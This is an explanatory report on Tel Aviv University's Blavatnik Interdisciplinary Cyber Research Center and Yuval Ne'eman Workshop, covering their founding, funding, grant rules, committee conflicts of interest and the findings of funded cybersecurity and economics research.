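# The Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center and the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop at Tel Aviv University

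## What are the centre and the workshop, and who founded and paid for them?

The Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center (the centre, or ICRC) opened at Tel Aviv University in Israel in 2014. It awards grants for research on cybersecurity and related fields, and hosts international conferences. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security (the workshop), a policy research group at the same university, dates from 2002. It publishes papers on national security and holds conferences for officers, politicians, academics and company executives. Isaac Ben-Israel heads both.

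Ben-Israel joined the Israeli Air Force in 1967, worked in operations, intelligence and weapons development, and retired in 2002 as the major general in charge of defence research and development, according to the EMET Prize's *Major General (Res.) Prof. Isaac Ben Israel*. He joined the university's academic staff the same year, and the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center's *Management* page lists him as head of the centre, the workshop and the university's Security Studies Program. He began chairing the Israel Space Agency in 2005 and sat in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, from 2007 to 2009. In 2010 he began chairing the National Council for Research and Development, a Ministry of Science body.

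### The workshop before the centre

Ben-Israel launched the workshop with the university's Security Studies Program and its Harold Hartog School of Policy and Government, according to the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *About* page. The workshop is named after Yuval Ne'eman, an Israeli physicist and statesman. At the second conference, in December 2002, Ne'eman lectured on trends in space research and chaired a session.

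The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Past Conferences* archive includes the programme of the first conference, held on 26 November 2002. Ben-Israel presented the idea of the workshop and then lectured on computer warfare, eight years before he led a national task force on that subject. Moshe Ya'alon, then the army's chief of staff, spoke on technology in building military forces, and the former prime minister Shimon Peres closed the day with a talk on science in security policy. Over the next two years the subjects ranged from missiles and nuclear energy to law, economics and the press, and one session in 2004 covered the use of animals in security work.

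By October 2026 the archive listed 119 conferences and 703 speakers, not counting Cyber Week and AI Week, the large annual events at the university. The speaker count is probably too low, because several early entries have a title but no programme.

The workshop also advises the state, and Tel Aviv University (2014) said it had supplied reports to the prime minister, the defence minister and the army for twelve years. Its best-documented early work of this kind was on space policy, which it began researching in 2005. In 2009 Peres, by then president, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu initiated a task force to examine the national space programme. Ben-Israel headed it jointly with Menachem Greenbloom, the director of the Ministry of Science. The government received the recommendations in June 2010, and a new space programme followed in 2012. Ben-Israel chaired the Israel Space Agency throughout,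 so he was helping to review a field in which he already held the leading public post. The work on cyber policy took a similar course.

### From a task force to a government agency

In 2010 the Prime Minister set up the National Cyber Initiative, a task force on how Israel should direct its resources towards cybersecurity, and appointed Ben-Israel to lead it. The task force had eighty members, according to Israel Defense's *The Fifth Fighting Space*. Ram Levi, a member of the workshop, coordinated its work. Deborah Housen-Couriel, whom the workshop lists as a fellow, co-chaired the committee on policy and regulation.

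Universities were a large part of the resulting plan. A 2011 Globes news report, *Gov't sets up national cybernetic taskforce*, mentions spending on basic research, academic centres of excellence, a supercomputing centre at an Israeli university and a sharp increase in student numbers. The plan also included measures for business, such as easing the export of cyber products.

On 7 August 2011 the cabinet adopted Resolution 3611, the Government of Israel's *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (2011), which created the National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office to recommend national cyber policy and promote its implementation. The Bureau's future head had to submit a work plan within 90 days of appointment, based on working principles that Ben-Israel had outlined. The first item listed for the plan was a request that Israel's higher education authorities examine the possibility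 of an academic research centre for cyberspace. Ben-Israel's council was to keep advancing his recommendations until the Bureau started work.

Ben-Israel's task force led to the agency that later co-funded the centre he heads. However, the resolution included only a request for the authorities to examine an idea, with no promise of a centre for him, no named university and no funding. The Bureau also had its own head, who answered directly to the Prime Minister (by 2014 this was Eviatar Matania), and it backed a research centre at a second university in the same spring. No account of the choice is available. Tel Aviv University wrote that the Bureau had selected it as the site of a "National Cyber Center", but did not mention criteria or rival candidates.

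The 2011 resolution created the Bureau, though the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop writes that the vote established a National Cyber Directorate. iHLS's *Israel is Among Five Global Cyber Powers* reported that the government later decided to merge the Bureau with the National Cybersecurity Authority. The Directorate resulted from that merger, so recent texts that call it a founding partner of the centre are referring to the Bureau.

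### The opening in April 2014 and the launch in September

The university announced the centre in April 2014. The Jerusalem Post's *TAU establishes new center for Cyber Interdisciplinary research* reported that the university had set it up in cooperation with the Bureau, with Ben-Israel as head and some 40 of the university's researchers ready to join. Joseph Klafter, the university's president, said the centre would build on existing staff, so it did not need a large staff of its own and was mainly a source of money and a meeting place for people in different faculties. The planned subjects included cryptography, network protocols, attacks on hardware, regulation, and the effects of cyber threats on society and business.

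The mix of disciplines reflected Ben-Israel's view of the problem. In *About the Nature of Cyber Warfare*, Ben-Israel (2016) argued that most cyber issues have technological solutions, but that nobody can understand the issues, or even foresee where the technology will go, without considering public behaviour, psychology, economics and law. He wrote that the centre employed about 250 researchers, roughly 70% of them in the exact sciences and engineering. The total was about six times the 40 reported less than two years earlier. Neither text defines "researcher", so some of the rise may be real growth as grants went out, and some may come from a broader count that includes students and project staff.

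The centre formally launched in September 2014 at the university's fourth annual international cybersecurity conference, with Netanyahu present. By then it was named after Len Blavatnik, a businessman and philanthropist on the university's board of governors. Neither of the April reports mentions him. Tel Aviv University credited the centre's "breakthroughs" with attracting partners such as the US Air Force, NATO and the chip maker Broadcom. The centre was then five months old, so earlier research at the university more likely attracted them.

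### Who paid, and how much

The centre's funding comes from a joint budget of the state and the university and from a gift by Blavatnik, and accounts of the centre can easily confuse the two. The second April report, iHLS's *Tel Aviv University's New Cyber Center*, is the most specific source on the joint budget. The Blavatnik Family Foundation's *Tel Aviv University* page describes the gift from the donor's side. The table gives the published figures, where NIS stands for new Israeli shekels.

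| Money | Amount | Purpose | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget, April 2014 | NIS 10 million, half from the state and half from the university | The centre | iHLS |
| Research fund, April 2014 | NIS 10 million a year to begin with | The centre | The Jerusalem Post |
| State commitment, September 2014 | "Major funding" over five years, no sum given | A national cyber centre at the university | Tel Aviv University |
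| Blavatnik Initiative, 2014 | $20 million | Several projects across the university | Tel Aviv University |
| Later Blavatnik grant | $16 million | The same initiative | The Jerusalem Post |
| Blavatnik total since 2014 | $65 million | The same initiative | Blavatnik Family Foundation |

The two April figures are compatible if NIS 10 million was the budget for one year and the partners meant to renew it. At that spring's exchange rate of about 3.5 shekels to the dollar, this was about $2.9 million a year. The state's half would have been NIS 5 million a year, or NIS 25 million (about $7 million) over five years. This estimate combines three separate reports and could be wrong. The starting budget may have covered some other period, the annual sum was only an initial one, and the university gave no figure for the state's commitment.

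Resolution 3611 capped the Bureau's own budget at NIS 4.5 million for 2011, left the cost of the wider programme to the Prime Minister and the finance minister, and contained no budget line for an academic centre, so it does not settle the question. The agreement between the Bureau and the university would settle it, but none of the accounts of the opening or the launch quotes that agreement.

Descriptions of the centre as a $20 million project are mistaken. The first Blavatnik gift of $20 million was for the whole Blavatnik Initiative, a programme for interdisciplinary research at the university, and the centre was only the first of its projects to be formally launched. The initiative also pays for a drug discovery centre, a computer science research fund, a fund for recruiting young faculty and another for student films. No published account states how much of that gift, or of the $65 million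 the foundation now counts, went to the centre.

Accounts differ on Blavatnik's role in founding the centre. Klafter said in September that Blavatnik had established it, and the Blavatnik Family Foundation states that its funding created it. The April reports suggest a smaller role, since they describe the centre as already open, with a head, a budget and two paying partners, and mention no donor. The gift may have been under discussion by then, and it may even have covered some of the university's half, because a university can meet a matching requirement with donated money. The published figures don't rule out either possibility.

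### Was it the first partnership of its kind?

Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in the southern city of Beersheba, has a good case against the centre's claim to be Israel's first institutional partnership between government and academia in cyber research. In the same month, April 2014, Ben-Gurion announced an $8.5 million agreement with the same Bureau. SecurityWeek's *Ben-Gurion University Gets $8.5 Million for Cyber Research Center* describes a three-year deal to develop CyberSpark, a research and development complex for multinational companies, business incubators, army units and university researchers. It included a "National Cyber Research Center" next to the campus, so the Bureau was backing a centre labelled "national" at both universities.

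Ben-Gurion University's CyberSpark project was also announced about three months before Tel Aviv University's centre. Netanyahu announced it at the CyberTech conference in January 2014, according to The Times of Israel's *BGU, government sign CyberSpark security R&D deal*.

Tel Aviv's claim to be first holds only on a narrow definition. It is safer to say that the Bureau backed two university centres in the spring of 2014 and that Tel Aviv's was one of them. The claim can be partly defended on the grounds that CyberSpark was mostly an industrial park, with the university as one tenant among many, while Tel Aviv's centre was a unit inside a university with a joint budget and a research fund. The word "institutional" may be there to make this distinction. But Ben-Gurion also had a direct agreement with the Bureau, and the agreement's stated aims included long-term theoretical research.

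Ben-Gurion's $8.5 million over three years was also a similar sum, at about $2.8 million a year, close to the NIS 10 million reported for Tel Aviv. SecurityWeek does not report how much of Ben-Gurion's money came from the state. If all of it did, Ben-Gurion received about twice as much state funding a year as Tel Aviv.

### How the two bodies fit together today

The centre and the workshop are formally separate but share their leadership and much of their public programme. In 2026 Ben-Israel was still director of the centre and head of the workshop, as Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Itzik Ben Israel* page shows. Gili Drob-Heistein, the workshop's executive director, also began managing the centre when it opened in 2014, according to Cyber Week's 2017 profile *Gili Drob-Heistein*. She still leads the workshop's staff, according to the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Our Team* page.

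The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Researchers* page lists Daniel Cohen, who studies influence operations and cyber terrorism, as a senior researcher at both the workshop and the centre. Lior Tabansky, the centre's head of research development, wrote his doctorate under Ben-Israel and the military historian Azar Gat. He and Ben-Israel published *Cybersecurity in Israel* in 2015. Yaniv Harel, the centre's chief strategy officer, previously worked in technology divisions of the army and held a senior post at the computer company Dell EMC.

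Cyber Week, the university's annual cybersecurity conference series, belongs to both the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center and the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop. The workshop calls it the "crown jewel" of its conferences, and the centre's *About Us* page lists it as one of three flagship weeks, alongside AI Week and DefenseTech Week.

The centre and the workshop differ more clearly in the rest of their work. The workshop offers advice and hosts debate on a wide range of security policy, including military strategy, missiles, nuclear energy, robotics and government decision-making. It has also had a steady interest in space and developed courses on it for the Security Studies Program.

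Its subjects also include artificial intelligence. Ben-Israel and Matania, the former head of the National Cyber Bureau, both helped shape Israel's cyber policy, and they also led a national initiative on AI strategy together.

The centre's distinctive role is to fund research. It runs a competitive fund open to many faculties, with its own committees and rules. It also accepts research commissions from companies and institutions and teaches a cybersecurity course for senior executives. By 2026 the centre said it had awarded "tens of millions of dollars", but gave no exact total or yearly breakdown. At the founding level of NIS 10 million a year, twelve years of funding would total about $34 million at the 2014 exchange rate, so the claim is plausible if the partners or their successors kept paying at about that level.

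## How does the centre decide which research to fund?

The centre awards grants through open calls. It publishes a list of topics and terms, researchers apply, and a committee of professors reviews the applications. The rules are easiest to trace for 2014 to 2016, when the National Cyber Bureau was a named funder. In 2025 the centre ran a call with a different partner, smaller maximum grants and fixed scoring weights.

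### A proposal's route in 2014–2016

Applications for the first round closed in January 2015. Blavatnik ICRC's *Call for Research Proposals 2015* required a two-page description of the research, a CV, a budget and a declaration of any other funding. The topics went well beyond computer security in the narrow sense and included the economics of cybersecurity, civil liberties, law enforcement and cyber warfare. Any active member of the university's academic staff could apply, with collaborators from Israel or abroad, but nobody could be a principal investigator on more than two proposals.

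The scientific committee then reviewed the proposals with the help of outside referees. Applicants who passed the first stage wrote a more detailed proposal, and the committee could call them in for a meeting. Applicants for small exploratory grants usually did not have to submit anything further. The committee could choose to award no grants in a given track.

A steering committee of representatives from the university and the National Cyber Bureau gave the final approval, so the state had a say in which grants went ahead as well as helping to pay for them. Applicants could not have learned this from the calls. In 2015 and 2016 the centre wrote that the decisions of the "academic committee", probably another name for the scientific committee, "will be final". Both accounts can be true if "final" meant only that applicants could not appeal. The Bureau's actual influence is harder to judge,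 because the calls do not show how many seats it held or whether its representatives ever refused a project that the professors wanted.

The centre made 56 awards from 101 proposals in this period, a success rate of about 55%. The committee also decided how to divide the money, so winners did not necessarily receive full funding. They had to report on their results every six months and again at the end, give public talks on their research and acknowledge the centre in their publications.

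### Tracks, caps and spending limits

Applicants chose a track based on the size and make-up of their team. The first four tracks below date from the first call, and the centre added the fifth in its *Call for Research Proposals 2016*.

| Track | Team | Cap | Longest project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Staff, or a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher with a senior colleague's support | NIS 80,000 in total | 1 year |
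| Single investigator | One principal investigator | NIS 250,000 a year | 4 years in 2015, 3 in 2016 |
| Collaborative | Two or more principal investigators | NIS 600,000 a year | 4 years in 2015, 3 in 2016 |
| Interdisciplinary | Three or more, from different disciplines | NIS 1,000,000 a year | 4 years in 2015, 3 in 2016 |
| Co-funded with companies | One from the university and at least one from each company | NIS 1,200,000 a year | 3 years |

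The company track has the highest cap, but it was probably not the most expensive for the centre. The centre expected companies to pay roughly half, so if the cap applied to a project's whole budget, the centre's share was about NIS 600,000 a year. An interdisciplinary project could cost it NIS 1 million a year. Ten projects at that level would have cost as much in a year as the whole founding budget.

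The spending rules favoured graduate students. Their scholarships could take up all of a grant, while technical staff could take at most 40%, travel 10%, equipment and literature 10%, and miscellaneous costs 5%. The last four limits add up to 65%, so a team that spent its full grant had to put at least 35% into scholarships. The university could also pay its principal investigators a salary supplement of up to 25% on top of the grant.

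The centre also became stricter about who could lead a project. In 2015 a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher with a letter of support could be the sole investigator on a main-track proposal. From 2016 they could lead only exploratory projects.

### The 2025 call

In 2025, the centre's partner was TAD, the university's Center for AI and Data Science. Blavatnik ICRC's *Call for Research Proposals 2025* replaced the separate caps with a single range of NIS 200,000 to 500,000 for a project lasting up to 24 months. Proposals could come from any scientific discipline but had to relate to both intelligent systems and digital trust, which includes cybersecurity.

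The maximum grant for a researcher working alone hardly changed, since two years at the old cap of NIS 250,000 a year also came to NIS 500,000, before inflation. The maximum for large teams fell far more. In 2016 an interdisciplinary team could ask for NIS 3 million over three years, six times the most any project could get in 2025. The new minimum also ruled out an exploratory grant of NIS 80,000.

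In 2025, reviewers based 40% of a proposal's score on scientific merit, 25% on interdisciplinary approach, 20% on societal impact and 15% on feasibility. A proposal with weaker science can therefore win. In an invented example, with each criterion marked out of 100, Proposal A comes from a cryptographer working alone on a hard mathematical problem, and Proposal B comes from an engineer, a psychologist and a lawyer who want to study online fraud.

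| Criterion | Weight | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific merit | 40% | 90 | 70 |
| Interdisciplinary approach | 25% | 30 | 80 |
| Societal impact | 20% | 70 | 70 |
| Feasibility | 15% | 80 | 80 |
| Weighted total | | 69.5 | 74 |

Proposal B loses 8 points on science but gains 12.5 on breadth, so it wins by 4.5. With the other marks equal, a proposal that trails by 20 points in scientific merit must lead by more than 32 in breadth to win, so the formula favours mixed teams only when the difference in breadth is large. It is a little odd that the centre gave breadth so much weight in a call with much less money for the teams that usually provide it.

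It is unclear how often breadth decided the outcome. Blavatnik ICRC's *Call for Research Proposals 2025 results* lists six winning projects but not their scores. Three of the six had no co-investigator, so researchers could win alone. The results also omit the number of applications, so the 2025 success rate cannot be compared with the earlier rate of 55%.

Researchers from elsewhere can also come to the centre as visiting fellows. Under Blavatnik ICRC's *Call for Visiting Research Fellows*, they must find their own funding, and visits typically last two to six months between November 2027 and June 2028. Applications close on 27 February 2027.

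### How many grants, and how much money?

The most detailed running total, from an older "About Us" page of the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center, is 95 funded projects and $8 million. The page is undated, but the latest event on it is the Cyber Week of June 2018, so the count probably dates from the following year, although someone could have updated only the numbers later.

The total averages about $84,000 per project, or roughly NIS 295,000 at the 2014 exchange rate. That is a little more than a single investigator could receive for one year, even though main-track projects could run for three or four. Many of the awards must have been exploratory, short or well below the cap. The 2025 grants, at NIS 200,000 to 500,000, are probably close to the old average.

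By 2026 the centre counted 101 grants. Subtracting the six from 2025 leaves 95, the same as the older total. If both counts are right and the older one dates from 2018 or 2019, the centre awarded no new grants for about six years. If someone updated the older count later, the gap could be much shorter. The public database of funded projects does not show how long the gap was, because its entries have no award dates.

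These numbers also make the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center's claim of "tens of millions of dollars" doubtful, even though the founding budget made that sum plausible. The six grants of 2025 cost at most NIS 3 million (less than $1 million), which brings the documented total to under $9 million. The larger figure may include company contributions, commissioned research or other spending. For research grants alone, $8 million up to the time of the older count is the safer figure, because it is given with a count of the projects.

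### Why the counts of people differ

The older page lists 250 researchers, 196 principal investigators and more than 220 graduate students for the same 95 projects. The centre's rules allowed several principal investigators per project, and these projects averaged about two. The centre describes more than 80 of the 196 as outside Israel or, more loosely, "worldwide". Sixty-five were faculty members at other research institutions working with Tel Aviv scientists. Some of the rest may have come from companies, since every partner company in the joint track had to supply an investigator.

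The centre did not define "researchers", a wider group that presumably includes the principal investigators and some of the people who worked with them. It cannot include most of the graduate students, because 196 investigators and 220 students already total 416 people.

Later counts again use different categories. In 2023 the centre had "50+" faculty members and "200+" cyber researchers, and by 2026 it had "60+" faculty researchers and had trained "250+" graduate students. The 250 researchers on the older page and the 250 students on the newer one are different groups, so comparing them doesn't show whether the centre grew.

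### Committee members who received grants

Several members of the 2014–2016 scientific committee also received grants from the centre, as did members of a later committee. Blavatnik ICRC's *Scientific Committee* page lists the later committee's seven members, all senior faculty at the university, whose tasks include examining research proposals. Four of them (Yuval Shavitt, Yehuda Afek, Gal Oestreicher-Singer and Udi Sommer) appear as grant recipients in the centre's *Funded Research* database. The committee page is undated, so they may have won their grants before they joined or after they left.

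Some grants have gone to the centre's own staff. One of the six grants in 2025 went to Yaniv Harel, its chief strategy officer, with Liron David of the university's computer science school as co-investigator. The results page lists the centre as Harel's affiliation. Lior Tabansky, the head of research development, received an earlier grant for a study of Israeli cybersecurity strategy, though possibly before taking up that post.

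Some overlap between committee members and applicants is hard to avoid when a fund serves mainly one university. The professors best able to judge a proposal on network security are likely to have proposals of their own. Banning committee members from applying would leave the centre with weaker reviewers or weaker applicants. Outside referees reduce the problem but do not make the final choice.

The usual safeguard is recusal, which means that committee members take no part in decisions on their own proposals or those of close colleagues. The 2015 and 2016 calls contain no such rule, nor does the web page for the 2025 call. The university may well have one in its general regulations, which a call for proposals would not need to repeat. These documents also contain no evidence that anyone judged their own application. Publishing a recusal rule, and who stepped aside in each round, would settle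 most of the doubt.

A comparable fund at the University of Haifa has a partial written safeguard against conflicts of interest. The Center for Cyber, Law and Policy's *Call for Proposals 2026* requires applicants to list three to five international experts, presumably as possible reviewers. The experts must not work at the applicant's institution, have supervised or studied under the applicant, have written a paper with the applicant in the past three years, or have a personal relationship with the applicant. But these conditions apply only to the listed experts, and the Haifa call has no recusal rule for committee members either.

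### Does the state still pay?

State money for the grants is easy to trace up to 2016. Both early calls end with an acknowledgement of "generous grants" from the National Cyber Bureau and the Blavatnik foundation. The evidence is weaker after that. The five-year commitment the university announced in 2014 would have ended in about 2019.

The 2025 call names no government partner. The centre's *2025 Impact Report* credits TAD as co-funder of the six new grants and mentions no state body in that role. The National Cyber Directorate, the Bureau's successor, therefore probably did not fund this round directly, though state money could still have reached the grants through the general budget of the centre or of TAD.

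The programme for Cyber Week in June 2023, however, still described the centre as "a joint initiative" with the Directorate (Blavatnik ICRC, 2023). This is weak evidence of continued funding, because the phrase appears in a passage about the centre's opening in 2014 and organisations often reuse such descriptions for years. It does not show that the Directorate paid for research in 2023 or that its representatives still approved grants.

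The Directorate is still involved in university research, as the named partner in Haifa's 2026 call. The Haifa fund offers up to NIS 100,000 for a year, or NIS 150,000 for work on biometrics. Its selection process resembles Tel Aviv's early one, with peer review, a scientific committee and final approval by a steering committee. Projects with matching money from outside the Israeli government get preference, which suggests that the state is paying for at least part of the grants. Tel Aviv's 2025 call doesn't name the Directorate, so it probably wasn't a partner there.

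Faculty members at any accredited Israeli institution, including Tel Aviv University, could apply to Haifa. The Directorate may therefore still support research by Tel Aviv's academics without giving the centre any money for grants.

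## What has the funded research found?

The best-known studies the centre has backed concern Bitcoin prices, companies that don't disclose cyberattacks, and internet traffic that took unusual routes through China. The first two produced clear numbers. The third led to a dispute about motive that routing data cannot settle. The centre also claims that its research has shaped policy, but it lists only the fields concerned, without naming any law or regulator.

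### How interdisciplinary are the projects?

The Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center reports that two thirds of its funded researchers come from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and one third from law, management, health, social science and other fields. These shares cover the fund as a whole, so they don't show whether researchers from the two groups worked together.

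Mixed teams seem to be a minority. Blavatnik ICRC's *Archive of Funded Research* has 90 entries, most of which list the researchers' departments. The table sorts the entries by the make-up of the team.

| Team | Entries |
|---|---|
| One named researcher | 35 |
| Several researchers from the same or closely related fields | 40 |
| Different fields, but all technical or all social (economics and psychology, for example) | 6 |
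| Technical and social fields together, or computer science with medicine | 9 |

About one project in ten paired researchers from different fields, such as an engineer and a lawyer. In one, Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineer, and Ronen Avraham, a law professor, studied which security warnings people respond to and when too many warnings make them stop responding.

The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the archive omits some researchers. It lists only the computer scientist Hanoch Levy for a project on protecting cloud computing and power grids, but Columbia University's *A grant from the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center (ICRC)* names two more researchers and says the money would mostly pay for a postdoctoral researcher for about two years. Some researchers also cross fields on their own. Nahum Kiryati, an electrical engineer, proposed to study how privacy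 law keeps university researchers from getting the surveillance video and medical images they need. The archive also has copying errors, including two cases of the same abstract under different titles, so all these counts are approximate.

The centre has funded research on a broad range of topics under the heading of "cyber". Besides encryption and malware, these include teams of surveillance robots, public shaming on social networks, and anxiety among heavy Facebook users.

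### Bitcoin prices at Mt. Gox

Neil Gandal, an economist at Tel Aviv University, and Tyler Moore, a security researcher at the University of Tulsa, led a funded project on thefts and shocks in the Bitcoin market. With two colleagues, they examined whether fraud could explain the rise in Bitcoin's price from about $150 to $1,000 in late 2013.

In *Price manipulation in the Bitcoin ecosystem*, Gandal, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) used data from Mt. Gox, an exchange that handled about 70% of all bitcoin trades before it went bankrupt in 2014. Someone leaked records of 18 million transactions during the collapse, according to CTech's *One Person Drove Bitcoin from $150 to $1,000, Study Finds*, and the team traced suspicious activity in them to two users. They reported that about 600,000 bitcoins, worth $188 million, were fraudulently acquired in the suspicious trades. Bitcoin's price rose by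 an average of 4% on days with such trades and fell slightly on other days.

On the 41 days when one of the two users, known as Willy, made no unauthorised purchases, the price fell by an average of $0.88, according to the team's summary for VoxEU. That adds up to a loss of about $36, so the price gains came on the days when Willy was buying. The team then used a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to check whether attacks on the exchange could explain the pattern. Only Willy's presence mattered, and it was associated with a daily rise of $21.65. At that rate, 39 days of buying would account for the whole $850 climb.

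The team concluded that a single actor was the main cause of the surge. The timing fits that conclusion, and the results were very similar on other leading exchanges, so the pattern was not specific to Mt. Gox's prices. The weakness is that Willy's trading days were not randomly assigned. A trader who preferred to buy when the market was already rising would produce a similar pattern, and controlling for attacks on the exchange does not rule that out.

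### Companies that keep quiet about attacks

Eli Amir and Shai Levi, of the university's management school, received a grant to study whether companies under-report cyberattacks. A well-hidden attack leaves no data to study. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) partly overcame this problem by comparing attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered.

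Companies lost about 3.6% of their market value in the month when a withheld attack came to light, compared with 0.7% for a disclosed attack. The researchers took the gap as evidence that managers disclose milder attacks and withhold more damaging ones.

The gap may overstate the difference in severity, because investors who learn that a company hid an attack may also penalize the company for the concealment or suspect that it is hiding more. The sample also excludes attacks that nobody discovered. The study therefore gives good reason to believe that under-reporting happens, but it cannot show directly how common it is.

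In a follow-up study, the same team (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2019) found that managers were less likely to trade shares on news of an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report it. When disclosure depended more on their own judgement, managers tended to trade on the information they were withholding. This strengthens the case for clear disclosure rules, which seem to affect how managers trade their own shares as well as what they tell investors.

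### Hacking attempts before company results

Roy Zuckerman, also of the management school, used data from a major supplier of networking equipment to study whether hackers try to steal company results before publication. According to Blavatnik ICRC's summary of the project, attempted hacks on the headquarters of public companies rose by up to 60% in the 14 days before a quarterly earnings release and returned to normal a day after it.

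Private companies in the same data showed no such rise. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general increase in hacking would have affected both groups. Zuckerman also controlled for the day of the week, seasonal effects and the overall level of malware.

However, Zuckerman found no significant abnormal returns (unusual share price movements) before the announcements, which might have appeared if many people were trading on stolen results. Perhaps most of the attempts failed, or the thieves traded too little to move the price. The study supports the claim that hackers want early access to earnings, but does not show that they often get it or profit from it.

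### Internet traffic through China

The internet consists of many separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce the addresses they can reach. Other networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them. If a network announces a route it should not, it may receive traffic meant for elsewhere, and its operator could copy that traffic before passing it on. Engineers call this hijacking when it is deliberate and a leak when it is accidental.

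Yuval Shavitt, an electrical engineer at Tel Aviv University, and Chris Demchak, of the US Naval War College, accused China Telecom of deliberate hijacking. Demchak and Shavitt (2018), in *China's Maxim*, argued that the company used its presence in North America to divert traffic through China. They identified four cases:

- Canada to Korea, in 2016
- the United States to Italy, in October 2016
- Scandinavia to Japan, in April and May 2017
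- Italy to Thailand, from April to July 2017

Route records can show that traffic took an unusual path, but not whether anyone intended it. Doug Madory, the director of internet analysis at the software company Oracle, who had helped stop the 2017 diversions, saw some truth in the article but did not claim to know the motive, according to CircleID's *China Telecom Accused of Misdirecting Internet Traffic* (2018). He also described a leak in December 2015, when the South Korean provider SK Broadband announced more than 300 routes of the US company Verizon for little more than a minute. Diversions that last for months are harder to dismiss as mistakes, though a careless operator could leave a mistake uncorrected for that long.

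In a statement that Weeks (2018) posted to a mailing list for network operators, China Telecom replied that the reports had no factual evidence and that their conclusion was "ungrounded". An engineer who worked on some of the diversions supports the claim that they happened, but the accusation that they were deliberate remains unproved.

The centre's role in this article is a little unclear. Blavatnik ICRC's *Advanced Attacks against Internet Security Protocols* presents the article as part of Shavitt's project of that name, but the project's abstract in the archive is about attacks on encrypted connections. Another of Shavitt's grants, for "Understanding IP Hijack Events", fits the article much better.

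### Tools for defenders

Much of the technical research aimed to improve defences. The computer scientists Yehuda Afek and Anat Bremler-Barr worked on attacks that overload the domain name system, the internet's address book. In one kind, attackers request huge numbers of made-up addresses under a real domain. Software that counts repeated requests can miss this because hardly any request occurs twice.

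Afek and Bremler-Barr developed faster and more memory-efficient ways to count how many different addresses people request under each domain. If one domain receives 100,000 requests for the same page and another receives 100,000 requests, each for a different address, only the second looks like an attack. They built a detection system based on this difference and reported that it was effective in their experiments.

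Irad Ben-Gal, an industrial engineer, tried to identify malicious websites from their colours and design. An early model was over 90% accurate "in some cases", and Ben-Gal planned to scale it up to millions of sites. At that scale, 90% accuracy would produce too many false alarms. If 1% of a million sites were malicious and the model classified 90% of each kind correctly, it would catch 9,000 malicious sites but also flag 99,000 harmless ones, so only about one warning in twelve would be right. Design features would therefore work better alongside other signals, and Ben-Gal found that adding information such as a page's keywords improved accuracy.

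Eran Tromer's group studied side channels, the physical traces a computer gives off while it works. It showed that the sound of a computer decrypting a message could reveal the secret key, even from several metres away. Ben-Israel wrote in 2016 that millions of people already used basic defences developed with these researchers. This is the largest practical effect reported for any project here, but the centre was less than two years old at the time, so some of the work may have begun without it.

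Blavatnik ICRC's *Publications* lists papers as the output of funded research, but the earliest date from 2014, before the first round of grants. One of those early papers, on keeping an attacker's programs away from a victim's in shared cloud computers, has almost the same title as a project in the archive. The centre may have supported some people before the first call, and it may also count earlier papers by researchers who later won grants.

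### Has the research shaped policy?

The centre claims that its funded researchers have shaped policy on internet traffic hijacking, cryptocurrency manipulation and Bitcoin regulation, national security strategy, and threat information sharing between competitors. A law or official decision that cites the research would be the strongest proof.

The claim is plausible for traffic hijacking, because Demchak and Shavitt named a specific company with equipment in North America, which governments there could act on. Their article appeared in *Military Cyber Affairs*, the journal of a professional association. CircleID wrongly described it as a publication of the Naval War College, which would suggest some official backing. The centre reported 40,000 downloads in the first month, more than for any other article in the journal. That shows wide interest, but not who the readers were or what they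 did next.

In the headline announcing the Bitcoin price study, Blavatnik ICRC said that its research "directly impacts policy". The study's publication in a leading economics journal gives regulators a reason to watch exchanges more closely, but it is not a change in policy.

The claim about national security strategy is the hardest to assess, because some of the researchers were also policymakers. Ben-Israel, whose task force led to the National Cyber Bureau, is a named investigator with Lior Tabansky on a project to develop a "unified theory of Cyber Power", so the head of the centre received one of its grants. Eviatar Matania, the Bureau's former head, had a project on why China, Russia and the United States cannot agree on rules for cyberspace. Both men influenced policy through public office, and Israel's main decision, in 2011, came three years before the centre opened. Much of the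 research is about decisions already made. For example, Blavatnik ICRC's *Publications* includes Dmitry Adamsky's 2017 article on how Israel arrived at its national cyber strategy.

Tabansky's PROGRESS method, which GFCE's *The Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center (ICRC)* calls a flagship project, may make a more practical contribution. It assesses the security of a whole sector of the economy, while most assessments cover one organisation at a time. It does so on the theory that a sector's resilience depends on how its members interact, so strengthening one may not help the rest much. The method is meant to produce an action plan for each vital sector.

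Three projects dealt with threat information. A company that warns others about an attack helps them protect themselves, but it may also help a rival or reveal its own weaknesses. If every company waits for the others to share, they all end up less safe. Aviram Zrahia, a researcher at the centre, set out to design a model for sharing under these conditions. Noam Shamir and Hyoduk Shin, both from management schools, examined when a company in a competitive market would gain from contributing to a shared database, and whether such a database helps the private sector at all. They were responding to legislation on information sharing. Tova Milo and Daniel Deutch worked on the computing side. The archive describes the projects' aims but gives no results.

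In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne recommended that regulators consider tighter disclosure requirements. The study is missing from the centre's list, although it contains the most direct advice to a regulator. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was already revising its rules at the request of Congress, so stricter rules alone would not prove that the study had any influence.

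### The six projects of 2025

The centre's latest grants all relate to artificial intelligence, as the 2025 call required. The August 2026 version of the centre's results lists titles and researchers but no abstracts, so the exact methods are not yet clear.

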